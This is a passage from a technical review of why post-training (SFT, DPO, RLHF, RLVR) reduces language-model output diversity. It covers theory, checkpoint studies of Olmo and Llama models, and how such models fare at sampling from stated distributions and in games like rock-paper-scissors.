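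*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. It holds for a model too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model can fit both peaks, and minimising either divergence will then lead it to the same target. The diversity of its outputs therefore depends on whether the target has more than one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues informally define a target as multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they find that common settings often produce targets that do not meet this definition.

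The first cause is the exponential in the formula. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. This ratio depends heavily on β. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer the better answer. With the same gap and β = 0.1, the model would give that answer 73% of the time. The argument is therefore strongest for training with a very small penalty, and weaker at the upper end of the β range that Slocum and colleagues report for RLHF and DPO.

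When two good answers differ in both reward and reference probability, both may keep substantial probability only within a narrow range of β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two peaks have rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, but the reference model makes the higher-reward peak about 6.7 times less likely than the other. The two are equally probable at β = 0.132, and each keeps at least a quarter of their combined probability only if β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. Below that range, the higher-reward peak gets more than three-quarters of the combined probability, and above it, the lower-reward peak does.

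### Answers with equal rewards

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential in the odds formula equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at any β. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player starts at 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors and the raters are indifferent between the moves, those percentages are unchanged at the optimum. Always playing paper against this player earns 0.10 points per round both before and after training. The optimum can therefore narrow a set of answers only if their rewards differ. Any narrowness among equally rewarded answers comes from the reference model or from training that does not end at the optimum.

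In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. If a model finds one correct method 15 times as often as another, perfect training removes the wrong answers and keeps the 15-to-1 ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second route to a single-peaked target, since the rarer correct answer remains rare. However, the imbalance existed before training. Total diversity may fall sharply because wrong answers disappear, while variety among the correct ones does not change. The ratio also stays the same if the penalty uses the forward divergence.

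### Typicality bias

Human raters may supply the missing reward differences. The typicality-bias hypothesis holds that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Zhang and colleagues model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and α is the weight raters give to familiarity. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing answers. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

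π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability among equally useful answers towards the ones that were already common. If the reference model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and γ is 2, the trained model produces the first joke two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. As γ grows, the probability of the first joke approaches 1.

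The exponent γ acts like a temperature of 1/γ applied to whole answers. Rescaling the probabilities of whole answers never changes their ranking, while rescaling one token at a time can make a different answer the most likely (Slocum et al.). Raising the ordinary per-token temperature therefore can't exactly undo the effect of γ.

Zhang and colleagues estimated weights of 0.57 and 0.65 from equally correct answers, which is the evidence for a positive α. Any part of those weights that reflects clearer writing belongs in r_true rather than in α.

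The estimates use the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the weight of 0.57 has to be converted first. For answers of 100 tokens, it corresponds to a weight of 0.0057 on the total. If the estimate carries over at all, γ is then about 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.57 at β = 0.01. Without the conversion, the formula would wrongly give an exponent of 6.7 at β = 0.1. The data support the direction of the bias much better than they support any particular amount of collapse.

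RLHF usually uses the SFT model as its reference, while Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a base model. The raters' typicality bias would then favour answers that are common in ordinary text, whether or not SFT had already made them common. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves the preference for conventional answers, because the raters do prefer them.

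### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Everything so far concerns the end point of perfect training, but other explanations concern the steps towards it. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post from June 2023, attributes mode collapse to the way reinforcement learning keeps strengthening an action after the model has learnt its value.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out a simple case in which a model has one adjustable number for each answer and training follows the slope of the average reward, with no KL penalty. Let a(A) be the advantage of answer A, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. They prove that

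rate of change of log(π(A)/π(B)) = π(A) a(A) − π(B) a(B)

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its current probability, because the model receives more reinforcement for answers it gives more often. If A and B have the same reward, the right-hand side becomes (π(A) − π(B)) × a, where a is their shared advantage. As long as some worse answer keeps the average reward below theirs, a is positive and the more common of the two gains probability relative to the other. If every possible answer has the same reward, a is zero and the probabilities don't change.

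For example, suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, an equally good correct answer B 20% and wrong answer C 40%. A perfect optimum with a KL penalty would keep the ratio of A to B at 2 to 1. Under the equation above, the ratio grows because A started out more likely than B. It reaches 3.2 to 1 by the time C has fallen to 10%, and about 8 to 1 by the time C has fallen to 1%.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a grid where two destinations earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. They trained with GRPO, a method that scores each attempt against others from the same batch, and added an entropy bonus. The model found both destinations early, but later went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would have taken it there 83% of the time, so the larger number of paths alone does not account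 for the result. Language is similar in that some ideas can be worded in many more ways than others.

The claim that collapse is inevitable under expected-reward training is too strong for RLHF, because the theorem behind it leaves out the KL penalty. The paper acknowledges that this penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. Large networks also share parameters among answers, so reinforcing one answer can raise the probability of similar ones.

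*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) studies reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, so its account applies to RLVR rather than to the preference stage. One of the two biases it identifies, selection bias, arises because training can reward only the answers it samples, and a small batch will usually miss a rare correct answer. In the paper's model, an unsampled answer counts as having no reward, even if it is correct. If β is 0.1, its odds relative to a rewarded answer therefore fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

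The second, reinforcement bias, is that correct answers gain probability in proportion to their starting probability. If one correct answer rises from 40% to 60% and another from 10% to 15%, the gap between them grows but the ratio stays 4 to 1. The diversity score that Gai and colleagues use depends only on each answer's share of the correct total, so reinforcement bias doesn't change it. In their model, the loss of diversity comes from selection bias.

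RLHF trains a model on its own samples, so answers it already favours could be reinforced more often, and answers it never samples could be missed. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model's growing preference for an answer does not produce more examples of it. If these dynamics are a major cause of lost diversity, RLHF should reduce diversity more than DPO does when both use the same data, reference model and β.

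### What the theory leaves open

Developers stop training after a limited number of steps rather than continuing to the optimum, so the model may have moved only part of the way there. At the optimum, plotting log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) against reward for many answers to one prompt would give a straight line with slope 1/β. A shallower line would mean that training had stopped before producing the full predicted sharpening.

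The prediction is also uncertain because a preference dataset often contains a given pair of answers only once, with a single vote. A model flexible enough to memorise that vote would set p to 100%, and the formula would then put no limit on the odds. How close p stays to the true share of raters who prefer the chosen answer depends on how well the model generalises across similar pairs and on when training stops.

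A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers right-or-wrong rewards, for which the ideal model keeps all the reference's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Suppose a network can't represent that model, and its best options are a varied model that is right 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, and a model that always repeats one correct answer, with a divergence of 6. The objective scores them at 0.95 − β and 1 − 6β, so the repetitive model scores higher whenever β is below 0.01, even though the ideal model is varied. The paper offers this mechanism as a qualitative prediction, and the size of the effect depends on what the network can represent.

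For games, the derivation's biggest weakness is how it treats the reward. The 55% preference for rock was an assumption, and a reward model trained mostly on essays and advice may rank the three moves in any order, or rank them differently when the prompt describes an opponent. The derivation also treats each answer's reward as fixed, while the value of a move in a game depends on how often the player makes it. If the reward came from rounds against an opponent who learns, rock would start to lose as soon as the model overplayed it, and training would make the model play it less. Raters who compare single moves can't provide this correction, because they can't tell whether "rock" came from a model that always plays it or one that plays it a third of the time.

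## Comparisons of checkpoints from the same training run

In theory, both SFT and preference-based fine-tuning can make a model's answers less diverse, so only measurement can show how much each contributes. The best evidence comes from model families whose developers release a checkpoint from every training stage. Outsiders had few such checkpoints when the debate began, and the first claims were about OpenAI models whose training the company had not fully explained.

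### The early dispute over RLHF

The dispute started with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model gave nearly the same answer every time to some prompts. For example, when asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97. The author originally attributed this to RLHF in the title, but corrected it after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it to imitate highly rated samples.

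A later post from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the base model behind both. Of the three, OpenAI trained only text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and it did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the other two.

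Four prompts are a small sample. One commenter also objected to the measure, because a model can have many plausible next words at every step and still end every story at the same wedding party. The same commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote sentimental, interchangeable poems, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. The measurements and this observation could both be correct.

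Kirk and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in 2023. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on summaries written by people and then by RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, although contradiction scores hardly differed. The RLHF model's summaries were also better as judged by GPT-4, which preferred them to the human-written summaries more often than it preferred the SFT model's.

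The researchers also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries of a post and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied as ordinary SFT output or more so, while RLHF output was slightly less varied than SFT output. The reward model's scoring alone therefore can't explain why the RLHF model's summaries varied less from post to post.

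Two of the paper's other results are harder to explain. Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty lowered both quality and diversity, although the optimum derived in the previous section implies that a stronger penalty should pull the model back towards the more varied SFT model. They also found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. The SFT data also differed in this case, because the examples came from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model.

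The diversity comparison left out the base model, so it shows what RLHF removed after SFT but not what SFT had already removed.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B that share one base model. The Think models, which reason before answering, went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then RLVR. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages with different data. Six further models, called RL-Zero, went through reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

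The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions of value. The table gives the change in the mean distance in meaning between pairs of answers, as a percentage of the base model's mean distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
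| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Sixteen answers from the base model had a Vendi score of about 3.4, meaning they were as diverse as about 3.4 completely different answers. The score for 16 answers from either finished model was about 1.8. The drop was largest for stories, from 6.9 to 2.6. Sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0 lowered its mean distance by 11%, so the gap at normal settings is somewhat larger.

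The −38 in the Instruct row combines two rounds of SFT. Instruct training started from the Think model after its SFT, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left. The second round, on broader data, raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that SFT can move diversity in either direction.

The starting point also affects the comparison between the two DPO stages. DPO removed 23 of the 62 remaining points (37%) in the Instruct line and 4 of 38 (11%) in the Think line. DPO was more damaging in the Instruct line by either measure, with a loss nearly six times as large in points and about three and a half times as large as a percentage.

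These averages combine very different results across tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered the score by 63 points on predicting a program's output, by 53 and 44 on two sets of news summaries, and by 48 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On grade-school mathematics, DPO raised the score by 21 points, and RLVR then lowered it by 37. The losses from DPO were fairly small on four open-ended tasks: 15 points for general instructions, 11 for questions of value, 9 for stories and 2 for difficult requests from real users. SFT lowered scores on the same four tasks by 47 to 65 points. On tasks where many different answers could be good, SFT accounted for most of the loss in both lines.

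### Training data and the choice of teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their training data. The Think examples came from two teacher models with related training, so a model that imitates them well will produce a narrow range of answers. The Instruct examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. After SFT, the Think model had lost clearly more variety than the Instruct model on 12 of the 15 tasks.

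The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, which the researchers acknowledge by writing that collapse "co-varies" with data. The two lines also differ in where SFT began, whether the examples contained reasoning and which pairs DPO used. No run changed only the number of teachers. Both lines finished with similar variety, so the broader data made little difference in the end. The researchers infer that data determines when a model loses its variety, and that raising the final level probably requires a different training objective.

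Most of the RL-Zero models had learnt little, so the variety they kept is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does almost no harm to diversity. On grade-school mathematics they were right on 50% to 61% of first attempts, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. One exception, a version trained for longer on code, solved about two-thirds of the programming problems in HumanEval, while the base model solved under a fifth. The mean distance between its answers was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Among correct answers, however, the distance was 0.07, against 0.12 for the base model. This last comparison is rough because each model's figure includes only problems with at least two correct answers, so the two figures cover different problems.

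### Suppressing the reasoning

Reasoning before answering might itself make the Think models' answers more similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each reply with an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer immediately. The mean distance between the final model's answers changed by less than 0.06 on every task except summarisation. Accuracy fell by 18 points on grade-school mathematics and 32 on HumanEval.

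Suppressing the reasoning restored much of the diversity in summaries, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it does not restore diversity on any task. On Reddit posts, the mean distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. The share that GPT-4.1 mini preferred to the reference versions fell from 38% to 12.5% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for news stories. Much of the recovered variety may therefore consist of bad summaries.

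For the other tasks, the result supports the paper's claim that the narrowing is in the model's weights, not in the format of its replies. The scores leave out the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how varied the reasoning is.

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Output diversity can fall because a model gives fewer wrong answers or because its correct answers become more alike. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of diversity among all answers with the loss among correct answers on six tasks that a program can check. They attribute 83% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The figure is 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (short programming tasks) and under 10% for HumanEval.

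The MBPP figure looks too low. According to the paper's averages, the distance between all MBPP answers fell by 0.202 from the base model to the final Think model, and the distance between correct answers fell by 0.132, which is 65% of the total. Correcting the figure doesn't change the broad pattern, which is that nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of wrong answers, while nearly all the variety lost on IFEval consisted of correct ones.

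The same data allow a test of the preference stage alone. The next table compares the Instruct checkpoints just before and just after DPO.

| Task | Accuracy before and after DPO | Mean distance between correct answers before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 73%, 77% | 0.098, 0.137 |
| Algebra | 56%, 51% | 0.110, 0.067 |
| Geometry | 26%, 23% | 0.140, 0.082 |
| IFEval | 79%, 79% | 0.171, 0.155 |
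| HumanEval | 63%, 73% | 0.109, 0.095 |
| MBPP | 32%, 33% | 0.098, 0.059 |

DPO made correct answers more alike on five of the six tasks. On algebra, geometry and MBPP, the distance between correct answers fell by about 40%, while accuracy rose only slightly or fell. In the Think line, where SFT had already made correct answers similar, DPO changed these distances by no more than about 0.02.

This kind of narrowing reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's score on grade-school mathematics from 56% to 80%, while the final Think model gained only 0.4 points on its 93%. Most of that difference arises because the Think model had few errors left to correct. A fairer comparison uses two models that each scored about 49% on algebra. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero trained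 on mathematics, but only 7 for the Think model with its reasoning suppressed, whose correct answers were half as varied.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

Varied text is only indirectly related to how a model plays games, where it may need to choose each move with a particular probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this by telling models which probabilities to use. The five targets were an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70–30 choice between two options, and two uneven distributions over five options. They asked for one answer per call, made 200 calls for each target at a temperature of 1.0, and calculated the total variation distance between the answers and the target.

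Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.04 on these five targets from chance alone. A player who always gave the most likely option would have an average error of 0.54, and one who ignored the stated probabilities and chose evenly among the options would have an average error of about 0.20.

The researchers ran the test on every stage of OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3.

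| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Average error | Increase over the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | 0.031 |

SFT accounts for 41% of the total increase in error, DPO for 44% and RLVR for 15%. The checkpoints ranked in the same order in a second run with a different random seed. Jang and colleagues caution that each stage builds on the previous ones, so the figures show how much the error grew at each stage, not what each method would do on its own.

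Base models were not good samplers either. The base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, about the same as choosing evenly among the options. They did respond to the instructions to some extent, since their errors on the 70–30 target were between 0.03 and 0.15, compared with 0.20 for an even choice. But on the uneven five-way targets they did little or no better than an even choice. Part of their advantage over the post-trained versions comes from spreading their answers out. Qwen2.5's post-trained version had an average error of 0.54, and its errors exactly matched those of always giving the most likely option.

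The prompts differed between base and post-trained models. Base models saw three worked examples first, while post-trained models received the bare question in their chat format. To remove this difference, the researchers gave every version the same examples and changed only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a fraction α of the difference back to the base model:

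weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 the tuned model, and α = 1.25 a model pushed 25% further in the same direction.

| α | OLMo-2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to final |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error grew with the size of the update in both families, so the prompt format did not create the effect. The format did contribute to it in Qwen2.5, whose error at α = 1 was 0.459 with the worked examples and 0.540 in chat format. That difference is about a quarter of the original gap between the base and final models. In OLMo-2, enlarging the SFT update by a quarter produced the same error as the real DPO checkpoint. Stronger imitation training could therefore raise this error as much as adding a preference stage does. The researchers did not scale the DPO update separately.

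Additional training of any kind might also have raised the error. Qwen2.5-Coder can be used to check this, because its developers trained the same base model on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions and answers. Its average error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203.

Public descriptions of Mistral-7B-v0.3 mention SFT but no RLHF, yet its error rose from 0.20 to 0.45. The error of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained with RLHF, rose from 0.19 to 0.34. The increase can therefore occur without a preference stage. The comparison does not show that RLHF leads to a smaller increase, because the two models also differ in their data, developers and many other respects.

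### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they reversed the probabilities, it answered B in all 200. The instruction affected the model's answers, but the model responded as if asked for the likelier option. In one version of the task, the log-odds of its top option over the other were 14.75. Producing a 70–30 split from those odds would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

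Changing the prompt hardly helped. The researchers tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including warnings about the bias and worked examples, and the average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. In one variant, they told the model to invent a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching option. For the 70–30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. The model did the lookup correctly every time, but its "random" numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. West and Potts found a similar weakness in other post-trained models when they tested random number generation.

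When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a list of 20 answers in one reply, or for the probabilities, the average error fell to 0.03. Writing down the probabilities is easy when the prompt has just stated them. The lists are more informative, but they were not random samples, because the model arranged the items to produce the right totals. Across ten separate lists for the same target, the items appeared in almost the same order, and lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails.

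A survey experiment gives better evidence that models contain information that is missing from their sampled answers, because the prompt did not include the correct distribution. Using 100 questions from American opinion polls, the researchers had GPT-4o answer as each of 100 fictional respondents and pooled the results. The pooled answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real poll results. Asking the model once per question to estimate how the public had answered reduced this to 0.22. In a smaller test, the researchers repeated 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, and 57 of them produced the same answer every time. Choosing fictional respondents to match the people who had taken the poll did not reduce the error.

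Models already had this ability to describe before post-training. Post-training slightly lowered the average error of Llama 3.1's lists, from about 0.08 to about 0.06, but raised the average error of plain sampling from 0.19 to 0.34. A game-playing model could therefore state its mixed strategy and leave the draw to a random-number program.

Closed models differ considerably in how accurately they sample. Over the same five targets, the average error was 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for the older GPT-4o. The developers have not released earlier checkpoints of these models, so the reason for GPT-5.4's lower error is unknown.

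### Shared answers and lost steerability

Post-training can reduce diversity beyond a single model's wording or random choices. *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reports that alignment reduces the diversity of models' concepts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) finds that post-trained models also produce very similar text across many model families and sizes. Shared training data could explain some of this resemblance, since models trained on examples from the same few systems will sound alike even if their developers' preference stages differ. Comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of shared data from that of preference training.

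A narrow default need not be a problem if users can easily override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this is possible. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made 12 copies per model and method. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

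The researchers tested the copies on held-out questions at regular points during training. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral prompts well before completing one pass through the training data. As training continued, they also lost the ability to take the other side when told to. Both effects also appeared on topics absent from training, and DPO and RLHF produced them too. For the same number of training steps, a weaker KL penalty left the models less able to take the other side when told to.

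To test whether the models were refusing an instruction they understood, Dierking and colleagues asked them which of the two answers expressed a given side, without asking them to adopt it. Their ability to identify the right answer declined at nearly the same rate as steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, they also failed to identify it. Outright refusal accounted for only a small share of failures.

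The loss was also reversible. The researchers took the final Llama 3.1 copies, in which recognition and steerability were both close to zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both abilities rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and steerability prompts had similar wording, so some of this recovery may be transfer between nearly identical tasks. Free-written answers were more robust than multiple-choice ones. Some models that could no longer select the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although further training eroded this ability too.

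The training in this study was deliberately one-sided, which makes the cause clear but exaggerates what happens in ordinary post-training, where many values and tasks compete. By contrast, GPT-4o in the 70–30 experiment had lost variety but was still steerable. It could not mix its answers, but it switched from A to B as soon as the instruction changed.

### Dividing the loss between SFT and preferences

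The two studies that followed a model from base to final version can be compared by expressing the change at each stage as a share of the net change. A negative share means the stage reversed part of the loss.

| Training run | Measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | Variety of meaning | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | Variety of meaning | 58% | 35% | 8% |
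| OLMo-2 (Jang and colleagues) | Error in sampling | 41% | 44% | 15% |

DPO's share of the diversity loss ranges from 6% to 44%, partly because the studies measured diversity differently. Karouzos and colleagues compared the meanings of whole texts, while Jang and colleagues counted single choices. A model's stories could become more alike without the model getting worse at simulating a coin flip. Training order also affects the share, because SFT always came first and DPO could remove only the diversity that SFT had left. None of these runs applied DPO directly to a base model, so they don't show how much diversity DPO removes without SFT first.

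Even so, these comparisons support some conclusions about cause. SFT alone can greatly reduce diversity, as the Think line shows for text and Mistral for sampling. The preference stage can reduce any remaining diversity further, as it did in the Instruct line, in OLMo-2 and in Kirk and colleagues' summaries. Dierking and colleagues found that SFT, DPO and RLHF all narrow a model when the training signal favours one side. They had no common scale for the strength of training across methods, so their results cannot be used to rank the three.

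The SFT share may also include the effects of preferences from earlier models. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers in the Think line, finished its own training with a stage that included preference rewards. A student that imitates its answers can inherit the resulting narrowness, all of which will appear to come from SFT when the student's checkpoints are compared. Fine-tuning text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples also brought preferences into the supervised stage, because raters had chosen the examples. Kirk and colleagues' two tasks fit this explanation. RLHF caused a large further loss when SFT had used summaries written by people, but they found no meaningful difference when SFT had used answers from a model already trained with RLHF. The tasks also differed in answer length, so a direct test would train one base model on human-written examples and another on examples from a preference-tuned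 teacher, then apply the same preference stage to both.

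## Games in which a predictable player loses

SFT and preference-based fine-tuning can both make a model's choices less varied, but a less varied player loses only if its opponent exploits this. West and Potts tested five versions of Llama 3.1, each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, against a program that could read their move probabilities. The five were the base model, Meta's own post-trained model (Llama-Instruct), and the models produced by three successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe (SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning).

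### A preference for seven

Before the games, West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models chose 7 most often but otherwise spread their answers fairly evenly. Post-training strengthened the preference for 7. The post-trained models' chi-squared scores were at least roughly ten times the base model's, with the SFT checkpoints closest to an even spread and Llama-Instruct furthest from it. Every 70B model's answers were less even than those of its 8B counterpart.

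For the 8B models, West and Potts raised the temperature until each post-trained model's next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The post-trained models' numbers were still less evenly distributed, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that were not valid answers.

When the models wrote lists of ten numbers, the totals became more even. At 70B, all three Tülu checkpoints had more even totals than the base model, with chi-squared scores of 18 to 23 against 29. But in Llama-Instruct and the last two Tülu checkpoints, the probability of each number depended strongly on its position in the list, so someone who knew the pattern could guess the next number more often than chance. The base and SFT models showed little of this pattern, so in the Tülu recipe it appeared at the preference stage.

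### Games against an opponent that reads the probabilities

Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors at a temperature of 1, with the earlier rounds of the game in its prompt. Before every round, a program worked out the model's most likely move and played the move that beats it. In a second game, hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

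| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Even random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

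The base model did best in every column, although even it lost more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it won.

Apart from small errors in the program's estimates, a model lost a round only when it made its most likely move, so its loss rate is how often the program guessed right. Against a player that chose every option equally often, the program would guess right 33% of the time in rock-paper-scissors and 14% in hide-and-seek. In rock-paper-scissors at 70B, it guessed right 49% of the time against the base model, 48% against the SFT model, 55% against the DPO model and 67% against Llama-Instruct. The SFT model was no easier to guess than the base model. It scored worse because it tied more often and won less often when the program guessed wrong. SFT made a much larger difference in hide-and-seek, where the program found the 70B base model 25% of the time, the SFT model 47% and the DPO model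 65%.

The SFT and DPO checkpoints share a base model, prompt format and sampling settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the preference stage. DPO lowered the net score in rock-paper-scissors by 9.5 points for the 8B model and 12.7 for the 70B model, and in hide-and-seek by 32 and 36 points respectively. With 5,000 rounds per model, the margin of error for the rock-paper-scissors differences is about 3 points if rounds are independent, and about 10 if rounds within a game tend to go the same way. The 70B model's drop exceeds both margins. Reinforcement learning after DPO changed the scores by at most 5.2 points.

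SFT lowered scores by only 4 and 6 points in rock-paper-scissors, but by 52 and 45 in hide-and-seek. This comparison is less controlled because the base model's prompts had a different format and sometimes different wording.

The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent difference.

It isn't obvious why ratings of ordinary answers should make a model hide in the same place. A poetry contest in the same study gives some evidence of what raters reward. Paid raters compared four-line poems by the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the final Tülu model, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. The base model's poem was rated the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant. Preference rankings correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08.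 Training on such preferences would favour pleasing text over surprising text, but the contest does not show whether this affects a model's moves in a game.

These results come from one family of base models, and none of the models reasoned before moving. The opponent also knew far more than a real one, who sees only past moves and has to find the pattern in them. West and Potts add that the loss of unpredictability could be good for safety, since agents often use mixed strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

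### A game in which the opponent's prizes set the mix

A model that reasons before it moves might work out the right mixture for itself. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies that the economists Goeree and Holt had used in a 2001 experiment with people. Two players, called Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row prefers the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column prefers them not to. With a base prize of $10, the payoffs are:

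| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $10 × k, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

Foster set the multiplier k to 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 10p + 20(1 − p) dollars from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right. Column will always choose the better option if these amounts differ, so Column mixes in equilibrium only if they are equal, which gives p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 10kq + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom, and these are equal when q = 1/k.

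Each player's equilibrium mixture therefore depends on the other player's prizes. With k = 8, Row can win $80 by matching on Top but should still play Top only half the time. Column should play Left one time in eight. If Row always played Top, Column could always play Right, and Row would never win the $80.

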